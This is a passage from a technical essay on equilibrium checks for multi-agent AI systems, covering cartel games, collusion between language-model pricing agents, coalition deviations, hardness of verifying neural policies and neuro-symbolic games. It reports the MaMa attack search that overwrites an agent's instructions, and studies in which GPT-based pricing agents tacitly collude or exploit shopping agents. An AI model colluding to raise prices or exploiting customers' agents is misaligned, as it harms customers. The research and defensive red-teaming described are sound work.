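*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language-model agents. One model designs a team, including its tools and who may communicate with whom. A second model then looks for the most harmful way to overwrite one agent's instructions, using 25 attempts in most of the experiments, and the designer revises the team in response. In one case, the designer added an agent to filter the instructions of a central planner. In the experiments, the resulting systems were much safer under attack and performed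 tasks nearly as well as systems designed for performance alone. These results are evidence of immunity but don't prove it, because the search only covers attacks that the second model can find.

### A stable cartel

Even if every premise holds, an equilibrium can be harmful. Suppose two sellers set prices at the same time in every round and earn these profits:

| | Seller 2 keeps its price high | Seller 2 undercuts |
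|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 keeps its price high | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 18, 0 | 4, 4 |

In a single round, undercutting is better whatever the other seller does, so the only equilibrium is competition, with a profit of 4 each. Now let the game continue without a fixed end, and let each round count δ times as much as the one before. Both sellers use the same strategy: keep the price high until someone undercuts, then undercut forever. A seller who follows this strategy earns 10 per round. One who undercuts earns 18 once and 4 per round from then on. Following it is at least as good if

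$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;18+\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 10\ge 18-14\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\frac{8}{14}\approx 0.57$$

The threat is credible because once both sellers expect competition in every future round, neither gains by raising its price. The profile is therefore subgame-perfect, and the cartel passes the check. Sellers who reprice weekly can easily meet the condition on δ, since an annual interest rate of 5% corresponds to a weekly discount factor of about 0.999.

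The punishment can be temporary. With δ = 0.99, a seller gains 8 once by undercutting, then loses about 6 in each round of competition. A two-round price war is therefore enough to deter undercutting, and the sellers can return to high prices afterwards.

Customers pay for this, but they are not players in the game. Adding them as a player with no decisions would not change the result of the check, since a player who cannot act never has a profitable deviation. The same table could describe two delivery firms that cover for each other's breakdowns, a form of cooperation most people would welcome, and the deviation gains would not distinguish the two cases. An operator who wants to protect customers has to state a separate requirement, such as a limit on the average price, and check it on the Markov chain that the profile produces.

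Computing an equilibrium can give a different answer from checking this one. Consider a program that uses value iteration, as PRISM-games does for objectives without a deadline. With one round left, it finds competition. With two left, it finds competition again, because the last round will be the same whatever happens now, and the same reasoning applies to any number of rounds. The program therefore reports a competitive market, although the cartel is also an equilibrium and the deployed agents may be in it.

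The same reasoning explains why a known last round can prevent collusion. Nobody can punish a seller after the last round, so both undercut in it. Play in the round before therefore cannot affect the last round, so both undercut there too, and so on back to the first round. This argument requires the one-round game to have only one equilibrium. If it had a second equilibrium in which each seller earned 9, the sellers could play that equilibrium in the last two rounds if nobody had undercut earlier, and the competitive one otherwise. Without discounting, a seller who undercut earlier would then gain 8 but lose 10, so collusion could last until those two rounds.

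A fixed end date protects customers less well if the check tolerates small gains from deviating, measured from the start of the game. As in Mailath and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cartel may then pass the check, because undercutting in the last of 100 rounds adds only 8 to a total profit of 1,000.

### Prices set by language models

Pricing agents may reach such outcomes without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being a program. The agents could communicate only through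 their prices.

The experiment used a standard demand function, so the incentives can be calculated. With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of about 22 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price of about 1.92 and earn about 34 per period from each. A firm that undercuts this price as profitably as possible earns about 41 for one period. By the same calculation as for the cartel above, the threat of a permanent return to the competitive price sustains the monopoly price whenever δ is at least about 0.39.

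Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The first included a repeated reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The first version led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Both versions gave the agents the same objective, so an operator who knew only the objective could not have predicted the prices.

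The agents' notes suggest one reason. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affects prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Across the original runs, agents also tended to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, and the response faded over several periods.

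These patterns are consistent with a cartel held together by threats, but they do not establish that the agents were in equilibrium, because prices can also stay high when neither agent notices that a cut would raise its profit. The deviation gain distinguishes the two explanations. If it is near zero, an owner who wants more profit has no reason to change its agent, and the high prices may last. If it is large, one owner with a better agent can end the high prices, so a regulator would sometimes prefer that a profile fail the check.

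Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, when the firms use different pricing algorithms, and when demand is noisy or differs between the firms. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. Some companies already use generative AI in pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

Other experiments have found other kinds of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tries to replicate a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms with a persistent memory divided the goods between them without communicating directly. The paper also describes 2026 work by Affonso on "vertical" collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. In that case, the platform operator, who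 would normally run the check, benefits from the harmful equilibrium.

### Several agents changing together

An equilibrium check does not cover agents that change their behaviour together. Brenguier gives the example of one person who controls both a laptop and a phone on the same network. If the operator knows this, it can treat the two devices as a single player, but often it will not know. Two owners may also rent the same language model from one provider, whose update changes both agents on the same day.

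Brenguier calls a profile k-resilient if no group of k players can change their strategies so that any member gains. A k-resilient profile that is also immune to t deviating players is a (k, t)-robust equilibrium. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1 with no immunity requirement. For the long-run average payoffs Brenguier studies, whether a game has a robust equilibrium is undecidable in general. If strategies must be deterministic, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

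Checking a given profile for resilience is simpler. For each member of each group, the checker computes the highest payoff that member could get if the whole group chose its actions jointly. The difficulty is the number of groups. With 20 agents, there are 190 pairs, which require solving 380 decision processes. There are 15,504 groups of five, which require solving 77,520.

The harder problem is that resilient profiles often do not exist, even under weaker definitions. A strong Nash equilibrium, for example, only rules out joint changes that benefit every member of a group. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma that has no such equilibrium. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Any player who cooperates can gain by switching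 to defection, but if both defect, both can gain by switching to cooperation together.

In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group can gain from a joint change that its members would have no reason to abandon afterwards. Mutual defection qualifies, because each player would abandon an agreement to cooperate. But with three players, even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist.

Liu and colleagues therefore look for the joint strategy that makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible. They count a group's gain as the average over its members, which suits groups that can share their profits. Their strategies may use a shared random signal, as in a correlated equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice is to let a coin decide which player defects:

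| Joint strategy | Gain for one player alone | Average gain for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 |
| A coin decides who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the coin rule, each player's expected payoff is 0.5. A player who always defects gains 0.2 in the half of cases where it was supposed to cooperate, an average gain of 0.1. Two players who agree to cooperate also gain 0.1 each, raising their payoffs from 0.5 to 0.6. Under every joint strategy, at least one of these two gains is 0.1 or more.

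A minimum of this kind always exists, but computing it is NP-hard when there are many players, even if each group contains only one player. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is fast when the game splits into small parts that interact weakly. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth of a graph that connects two players if both affect the same player's payoff. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree. Under a standard hardness assumption, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. The algorithm would suit a supply chain in which each firm deals with a few neighbours. It would not help much in a market where every seller's price affects every other seller's profit, because all the sellers are connected.

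Resistance to joint deviations is also not always desirable. In the pricing game, competition gives each seller 4, and both gain 6 per round if they raise their prices together. Competitive pricing would therefore fail a test that requires resistance to this change. An operator has to decide which groups to deter from deviating together and which agreements it would prefer to fail.

### Why individual incentives still matter

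Defenders of equilibrium checking can accept these limits and still argue that removing individual incentives to deviate is worthwhile. If a profile has a large deviation gain, an owner can exploit it just by improving its own agent, without a partner or bad intentions. Joint deviations usually require coordination, and the partners may cheat each other. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, for example, either player can gain 0.4 by breaking an agreement to cooperate while the other keeps it.

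Training agents to be kind is not a full substitute for an equilibrium check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent acting for an owner often should not be generous. A finance agent should not give away its owner's money, and a negotiating agent should not split the difference when a better deal is available. If agents are supposed to pursue their owners' interests, cooperation between them has to serve those interests.

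A failed check is also useful because it produces a specific strategy that exploits the system, which the operator can use to correct the rules or the model. The calculation can also help an operator break up a cartel, for example by paying a one-time bonus to a seller who undercuts. In the pricing game with δ = 0.99, the bonus would have to exceed 586 to make undercutting profitable if the sellers threaten permanent competition, but only 3.83 if they threaten a two-round price war. A modest bonus would therefore work only against the shorter punishment.

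## Why the check cannot enumerate a neural policy

The equilibrium check needs a list of each policy's possible memory states to build its combined states. A trained neural network does not come with such a list, and for most networks nobody could write one.

### Counting the memory states

A language model remembers only the text in front of it, called its context, so every possible context counts as a memory state. If the context holds 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible contexts is

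$$50{,}000^{1{,}000}\approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The earlier example that needed eight petabytes of storage had only 10¹⁵ combined states.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any large language model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. Each step adds a sampled token and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context of at most three tokens has only 14 possible contexts, and the researchers recover the whole chain by prompting the model with each of them. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the chain has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero transition probabilities. Newer models have longer contexts and therefore far more states.

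Most of these contexts are gibberish. For a context of 1,000 tokens, *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of meaningful contexts is roughly the vocabulary size times b⁹⁹⁹, where b is about how many tokens can sensibly follow any given text. With b = 10, this is still 5 × 10¹⁰⁰³. An equilibrium checker could not check only the meaningful contexts, because a deviating agent can send gibberish if it gains by doing so.

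The range of messages the other players can send matters more than the size of the context. If they choose one of ten messages in each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A single message of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possibilities if they can write freely.

Agents that read sensors pose a similar problem because a position or a speed can, in principle, take infinitely many values. A computer can represent only finitely many, but still too many to list. For example, a small recurrent network that carries 32 numbers of 32 bits each from one step to the next has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible memory states. Rounding these numbers to a coarse grid would shorten the list, but the network may act differently at two points that round to the same value, in which case the checker would be examining a different policy from the deployed one.

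### Evaluating a profile is the easier half

The check compares two payoffs, and only the best payoff from deviating requires going through the possibilities. An operator can estimate the payoff from following the profile by running the agents together and averaging the results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 9,600 runs are again enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however large the networks are.

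Simulation does not bound the best deviation in the same way, because each run tests only the strategy the player uses in that run. Suppose that exactly one 50-bit message leads to a large gain. A million random messages would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including it, so finding no gain among them is very weak evidence that no such message exists.

### A small game that is hard to check

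A simple game shows that finding the message without trying every possibility is, in the worst case, as hard as a famous problem in logic.

Agent 1 sends n bits, one per step, and agent 2 then grants or refuses a request. Agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 if agent 2 grants the request and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 gets the same payoff whatever happens. The game is deterministic and needs only 2n + 3 states: a start, one state for each position and bit, and the two outcomes.

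Agent 2's policy is a fixed network that grants the request exactly when the bits satisfy a Boolean formula φ. The formula is a list of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions of the form "this bit is 1" or "this bit is 0". The network uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Write the three conditions in clause i as numbers ℓᵢ₁, ℓᵢ₂ and ℓᵢ₃, where a condition on bit xⱼ is either xⱼ or 1 − xⱼ. The network computes

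$$y_i=1-\max\big(0,\;1-\ell_{i1}-\ell_{i2}-\ell_{i3}\big),\qquad g=\max\big(0,\;y_1+\dots+y_m-(m-1)\big)$$

Each yᵢ is 1 if its clause holds and 0 otherwise, so g is 1 if all the clauses hold and 0 otherwise. For example, the clause "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1" becomes 1 − max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which is 0 only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. A formula with 430 clauses needs just 431 ReLU units.

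Suppose that agent 1 currently sends all zeros. If these satisfy φ, there is nothing left to decide about the formula. Otherwise agent 2 refuses, agent 1 gets 0, and the deviation gains are

$$g_1(\sigma)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if some choice of bits satisfies }\varphi\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g_2(\sigma)=0$$

The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no choice of bits satisfies φ. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in all cases unless P = NP. Checking an equilibrium in which one player's policy is a network is at least as hard as this problem.

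Allowing a tolerance ε does not make the check easier, because the gain from deviating here is either 0 or 1, and the problem is equally hard for every ε below 1. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's hardness proof for automata, the gain was far too small to matter in practice. Switching to subgame perfection, which was easier to check for automata, does not help either. If φ cannot be satisfied, agent 1 gets 0 after every history and the profile is subgame-perfect. If φ can be satisfied, then after some history agent 1 can gain by changing one bit, but finding that history means finding almost all of a satisfying message.

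It is also easier to prove that a profile fails than that it passes. Anyone can confirm a failure by sending the winning message, but a pass may have no short proof, and computer scientists generally expect that for some formulas none exists.

Similar results exist for Boolean games, in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and wants its own formula to come out true. Ianovski (2017), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, proves that checking whether a randomised profile is an equilibrium, with any number of players, is hard for the class coNP^#P. The "#P" part refers to counting satisfying assignments, which is needed to calculate expected payoffs exactly, and the "coNP" part refers to going through the deviations. Simulation can replace the counting if a small error is acceptable, but the check must still go through the deviations.

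### Are trained networks as hard as formulas?

Checking whether any message leads to a grant is a special case of a standard problem in neural network verification, which is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, using the same clause units as above. Its inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

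These are worst-case results, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to negotiate to encode a difficult formula. Even networks that do encode formulas can be easy to verify at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of under two minutes per network. The hardness proof rules out a method that is fast for every network, but it does not establish the size at which real networks become too hard to verify.

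Some policies, however, are hard to check by design. Suppose that agent 2 grants any request containing a secret 128-bit code, and its software stores only a cryptographic hash of the code, so finding the code means breaking the hash. An all-knowing checker would reject this profile, because agent 1 could gain by sending the right code, and the definition of deviation gain includes deviations that nobody could find. But an owner who doesn't know the code would have one chance in about 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing it, so the arrangement is stable in practice.

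If the game has no time limit, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, cite a proof that it is undecidable whether games with neural components can ever reach a given set of states, even when nothing in the game is random. Roughly, a system that does exact arithmetic in a loop can store unlimited data in the digits of one number, so it can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Real hardware rounds its numbers, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but the checker then faces counts like 10³⁰⁸ again.

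### What current verifiers can handle

Verification tools compute bounds on what each layer can output for a whole range of inputs, rather than listing the inputs one by one. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the range into smaller cases and recompute the bounds for each. They might split, for example, on whether a particular ReLU unit outputs zero.

The method has improved quickly. *Reluplex* was developed on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its verification runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

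Networks with memory are harder to verify, because a verifier has to track how each decision affects all the later ones. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies systems of one or more recurrent networks acting in a shared environment. It proves that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable and that questions without such a limit are undecidable in general, although the paper's tool can answer some of the unlimited ones.

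| Network | Size | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 questions about ranges of flight situations | All answered |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million parameters | 18 questions about small changes to pixels | Best tool answered all |
| Six image classifiers trained for robustness | Seven-layer networks | 60,000 questions about small changes to pixels | 2,994 unanswered after 1,000 s each |
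| Lunar lander with memory | Two recurrent layers of 32 units | Is the tilt within a bound after ten steps? | 396 to 553 s |
| Pole balancer with memory | One recurrent layer of 32 units | Does the pole always stay within a given angle? | Two of four bounds unanswered after 10,000 s |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but the questions about it concern only small changes to the pixels of a single image. An equilibrium check has to cover everything a deviating player might do at every step of the game. Hosseini and colleagues tested two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the tests stopped at nine steps. The transformers in the 2026 competition share their general architecture with language models, and included two image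 classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Language models have billions of parameters, and each token they write is a separate step.

A tool like that of Hosseini and colleagues could check for profitable deviations in a game without chance or randomised policies, although they did not study equilibria. The operator would make the deviating player part of the environment, which the tool already allows to behave in any possible way, and check whether that player's payoff can ever exceed its current one. If the game also involves chance, the tool would treat lucky outcomes as if the deviator could choose them, so a gamble that succeeds one time in 100 would count as a sure success. The tool might then report a profitable deviation where none exists, but if it reported none, that would still prove there is none.

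The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample.

### Memory that other players cannot see

Many AI agents sample private notes or reasoning and reread them later, so the other players have to guess what these agents remember. Rajasekaran and Vardi exclude this case.

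Suppose a sales agent starts by privately sampling a note that reads "firm" or "flexible" with equal probability. It accepts offers of 26 or more if the note reads "firm", and offers of 10 or more if it reads "flexible". A procurement agent values the good at 50 and can make one offer. Its policy is to offer 26, which always earns it 24. Offering 10 would earn it 40 half the time, an average of 20, so it has no profitable deviation.

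A checker that includes the note in the combined state and lets the procurement agent see it would wrongly report a deviation gain of 8, because the agent could offer 26 when the note reads "firm" and 10 when it reads "flexible", for an average payoff of 32. Extra information can never lower a player's best payoff, so a profile that passes such a check is a Nash equilibrium, but one that fails may still be an equilibrium when the agent cannot see the note.

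To get the right answer, the checker has to track what the deviating player can infer. If the procurement agent could make two offers at no extra cost, it would start with 10, and a refusal would reveal that the sales agent is firm. It could then offer 26 and earn the full average of 32, so offering 26 at once would no longer be a best response. In general, the deviating player faces a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the relevant state is a probability distribution over the other agents' memories. This distribution is a single number when there are two possible notes, but it is too large to write down when there are 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts.

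Subgame perfection also requires checking histories in which another player took an action to which its policy gives probability zero. Bayes' rule would divide by zero after such a history, so the checker needs an additional assumption about what that player remembers.

### Situations that training never reached

Subgame perfection also requires good decisions after off-path histories, but ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn them. For example, two users who learn the channel game from their own results could arrive at profile C, in which user 2 would mistakenly wait if neither had sent in the first step. Both succeed every time, and their experience would not correct the mistake because the situation never comes up.

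Training usually includes some random exploration, but it reaches only histories close to normal play. If each agent departs from its strategy in 1% of its decisions, a history that requires five particular departures occurs at most about once in ten billion games. A training run of a billion games would probably never produce that history.

A network produces an output even in situations that were absent from its training data. It often generalises well, and language models depend on this. GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens but has 10⁹⁶³² transition probabilities, so its behaviour in nearly every context comes from generalisation. However, good behaviour in ordinary new situations gives a checker only weak evidence about situations that an opponent has picked because the network handles them badly.

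Such failures were common in one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its designers trained two small networks to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence they generated many variations with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. They also searched these boxes for errors during training and trained the networks to correct them. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 boxes in the competition contained a point that the network misclassified. Some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence, so the figure may overstate the practical risk.

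Off-path behaviour matters for Nash equilibrium too, because one player's deviation can lead to histories the other players never saw in training. In the bit-sending game, agent 2 may have seen only the message agent 1 normally sends. Whether agent 1 can gain by deviating depends on how agent 2 responds to the other messages.

### When a certificate expires

A passed check applies to one exact set of policies. If an owner then updates its agent, say agent j, the result may still hold approximately, provided that the new policy is close to the old one. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that no player could gain more than ε before the update, and that after every history the agent's new action probabilities are within total variation distance d of the old ones. To the other players, agent j is part of the environment, so the earlier argument about errors in transition probabilities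 applies. For a game of H steps, it gives

$$g_j\le\varepsilon+Hd,\qquad g_i\le\varepsilon+2Hd\quad\text{for every other player } i$$

The bound for agent j is tighter because its best payoff from deviating depends only on the other agents' policies, which have not changed. With H = 20 and d = 0.001, the update adds at most 0.02 to agent j's deviation gain and at most 0.04 to any other agent's.

However, d has to hold after every history. Two versions of a network may agree in a million test conversations and differ completely in an untested one that a deviating agent would choose. Proving that they are close after every history is another verification problem of the kind just described.

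Changes to prompts are easy to overlook. A language model reads its instructions as part of the context, so rewording one sentence changes the agent's context in every future conversation, even though the weights are the same. A new tool gives its owner more ways to deviate, and may also change how the other agents fare if the policy starts using it. An agent that keeps notes from one week to the next can change without any update, so a check run on the assumption that its notes start empty may not apply after ten weeks of note-taking.

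Even the software that runs the network can affect whether an input counts as a violation. Ladner and colleagues point out that rounding errors can change the result for an input very close to a boundary, so they fixed the version of the software that judges counterexamples. They acknowledge that no such rule can settle these borderline cases for every implementation.

On a busy platform, certificates could expire faster than the operator can renew them. If 20 owners each update their agents once a month, some agent changes every 36 hours on average. A full check that takes three days would usually be out of date before it finished.

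## Keeping the decisions finite when a network is involved

A checker cannot list the memory states of a large neural policy, but it may not have to if the network does only part of the agent's work. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention existing systems that divide the work this way, such as self-driving cars that use a network to classify camera images and aircraft controllers that use one to advise on avoiding collisions. In these systems, the network reduces an unlimited range of inputs to a few categories, and conventional rules choose the action.

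### A network that perceives and rules that decide

A neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game has this division built in. The environment has a continuous state, such as positions and speeds. Each agent has finitely many local states and actions, and a neural network that maps the current situation to one of finitely many percepts. The percept and the local state determine which actions are available. After all the agents choose their actions, their local states change at random with known probabilities, and the environment's state changes by a fixed formula.

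Yan and colleagues model two aircraft this way. Each has a collision-avoidance system, VerticalCAS, made of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes in the relative altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It has seven hidden layers of 45 units and scores nine possible new advisories, such as "do not climb". The pilot then chooses zero acceleration or one of two accelerations that the advisory allows. The pilot's local state is a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which tends to fall when the pilot ignores an advisory and recover when the pilot complies.

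The networks limit the pilots' actions, but the model still gives every strategy access to the full state of the game. One pilot's choice may therefore depend on the other's trust level, which a real pilot could not observe.

### Unfolding the game from one starting point

Only finitely many histories can arise from a given starting state over a fixed number of steps, because each agent has finitely many actions and each joint action has finitely many outcomes. Yan and colleagues build the tree of all these histories and run the networks at each one. They don't need to analyse a network's internals, so the method works for any network that a computer can run. An earlier approach to the same aircraft problem encoded the networks as constraints, which scales poorly.

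The tree is an ordinary finite game, and backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of it. As in the contract example, however, choosing the best equilibrium at each step can give a poor total for the whole game. To find the highest total, Yan and colleagues write down the equilibrium conditions for all histories together. For two players, let μᵢʰ be player i's action probabilities after history h, Vᵢʰ its expected payoff from there on, and Zᵢʰ(a) its expected payoff if the players choose the joint action a after h. The conditions are

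$$V_i^h=\sum_{a_1,a_2}\mu_1^h(a_1)\,\mu_2^h(a_2)\,Z_i^h(a_1,a_2),\qquad V_i^h\ \ge\ \sum_{a_j}\mu_j^h(a_j)\,Z_i^h(a_i,a_j)\ \text{ for every action } a_i$$

$$Z_i^h(a)=r_i(h,a)+\sum_{h'}\delta(h,a)(h')\,V_i^{h'}$$

where rᵢ(h, a) is the immediate reward and h′ runs over the histories that can follow. The inequality rules out profitable one-step deviations after every history, so the solutions are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. An optimiser then looks for the solution with the largest V₁ + V₂ at the start.

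The program is nonlinear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by each other and by unknown payoffs. With three actions per player, it has up to 8 variables and 34 constraints for each history before the last step, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

The result covers only the chosen starting state. If the aircraft start 51 feet apart vertically instead of 50, the networks may issue different advisories, and the operator needs a new tree.

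### Improving the total one path at a time

For larger trees, Yan and colleagues use an approximation called frozen subgame improvement. It starts from the equilibrium that backward induction finds, then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a history, for example at random.
2. Freeze the strategies and payoffs everywhere except at that history and the ones leading up to it.
3. Solve the much smaller nonlinear program for the part that is still free, and merge the answer with the frozen part.

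The profile remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium after every round, and the total payoff never falls. In the contract example, where backward induction chose the trial period over the contract, one round is enough if the algorithm picks the path into the trial, because it can then change the trial's outcome and the opening choice together. It moves the trial to the equilibrium worth 1 to each agent. The procurement agent then prefers the contract, which is worth 2 to it, and the total payoff rises from 6 to 102.

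But the algorithm can get stuck. Suppose two different trials are each worth 3 to both agents at first. Lowering the value of one trial achieves nothing while the other is frozen at 3, because the procurement agent would choose the frozen one instead. Changing any one path leaves the total at 6, although lowering both values would still give 102.

### Parking and collision avoidance

In the first experiment, two vehicles drive to two parking spaces on a 5 × 4 grid. Vehicle 1 moves two cells at a time and vehicle 2 moves one. Each vehicle loses 1 per move until it parks, and in one version vehicle 2 earns a bonus of 5.5 for visiting a particular cell early. In the search for Nash equilibria with the bonus, backward induction found a profile with a total payoff of −5.0, and frozen subgame improvement found one with −4.5.

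For correlated equilibria, where the vehicles can share a signal, both methods reached a total of −1.5 with a horizon of eight moves. With six moves, backward induction sent vehicle 2 to collect the bonus and vehicle 1 to the nearest space. Vehicle 2 then had too little time to reach the other space, and the total was −2.5. The improved profile parked both vehicles and had a higher total. These games have only 258 states with six moves and 386 with eight. Backward induction took 0.6 to 4.9 seconds, and the improvement steps took up to 3.8 seconds.

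The aircraft experiment uses the trained networks. The aircraft start 50 feet apart in altitude, and a near mid-air collision means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. When each pilot's payoff is the vertical separation at a chosen moment, the pilots reach a safe distance sooner in equilibrium than in a zero-sum game where the other aircraft tries to keep them close. A second version also rewards trust and penalises fuel use:

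| Trust updates | Horizon | States | Building the model | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Altitude difference | Advisories ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 s | 100 | 0.06 s | 0.1 s | 82 ft | 0 |
| Certain | 3 s | 836 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 123 ft | 0 |
| Certain | 4 s | 6,997 | 37 s | 8.0 s | 199 ft | 25% |
| Random | 2 s | 251 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 82 ft | 0 |
| Random | 3 s | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 1.5 s | 123 ft | 0 |
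| Random | 4 s | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 27 s | 199 ft | 20% |

Building the model soon takes far longer than solving it. With random trust updates, each extra second multiplies the number of states by about 12, so a ten-second horizon would need around 10¹¹ states. VerticalCAS covers up to 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation.

The altitude difference of 199 feet probably reflects how Yan and colleagues defined the rewards. Up to 200 feet, pilots earn more for greater separation and for trust. Beyond 200 feet, both rewards stop and only the fuel penalty remains, so the pilots do best just below the intended safety limit.

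The parking game contains no trained network, because its percepts are the exact grid cells. The aircraft times cover only backward induction. The experiments therefore show that frozen subgame improvement can find better equilibria and that the method can handle real networks, but they do not measure frozen subgame improvement on a game with a real network.

### Regions instead of single states

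When the players have directly opposed objectives, an algorithm can cover all starting states at once. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a ReLU classifier divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and gives the same percept throughout each one. If the rewards are also constant on such regions and the movement rules are regular enough, all states in a region have the same value at each stage of value iteration.

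In each round, the algorithm splits the regions until every state in a region leads to the same next regions under each joint action. It then picks one state per region, solves the one-shot game there by linear programming, and assigns its value to the whole region. This relies on a zero-sum one-shot game having a single value, which games with separate objectives generally lack.

The researchers tested the method on two vehicles parking in a continuous 4 × 4 square, using a simple linear model for perception instead of a deep network. It converged after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. The final partition had 4,096 regions for each of one vehicle's two possible parking choices. In one corner, where a crash was unavoidable, the vehicle took a detour to delay it, because later losses count for less. As in PRISM-games, the stopping rule gives no bound on the remaining error.

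### When one side sees only the network's output

A real agent usually knows only what its network outputs. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) models this for one of two players. The other player sees everything, including the first player's percepts, and has the opposite objective. This is a worst-case assumption, but it makes the problem easier because the second player can work out exactly what the first believes, so neither has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs.

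The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and gradually narrows the gap between them. Both bounds are valid whenever it stops. In one test, a pursuer earns 100 each time it catches an evader in a 3 × 3 area, and it perceives its own position through a network with just 14 hidden units. With a discount factor of 0.7, the bounds were 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes, and 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours. With two pursuers, the bounds were still 14.1 and 39.9 after two hours.

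The method also shows how perception errors affect play. With a less accurate network, the pursuer often misjudged which cell it was in, and the evader hid in places where the pursuer would never go because of these errors. In a second scenario, a car uses a network trained on real traffic video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. The algorithm often found a safe driving strategy, but from one starting position the network detected the pedestrian's intention so late that the algorithm could not find a strategy that was always safe. In 2024, the group followed up with a method that computes strategies during play instead of in advance.

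All these methods synthesise new strategies around a perception network. They do not certify an already trained policy that maps observations directly to actions, and the hardness results above still apply to such policies. An operator could use the unfolded tree to check given strategies, but only if those strategies are finite.

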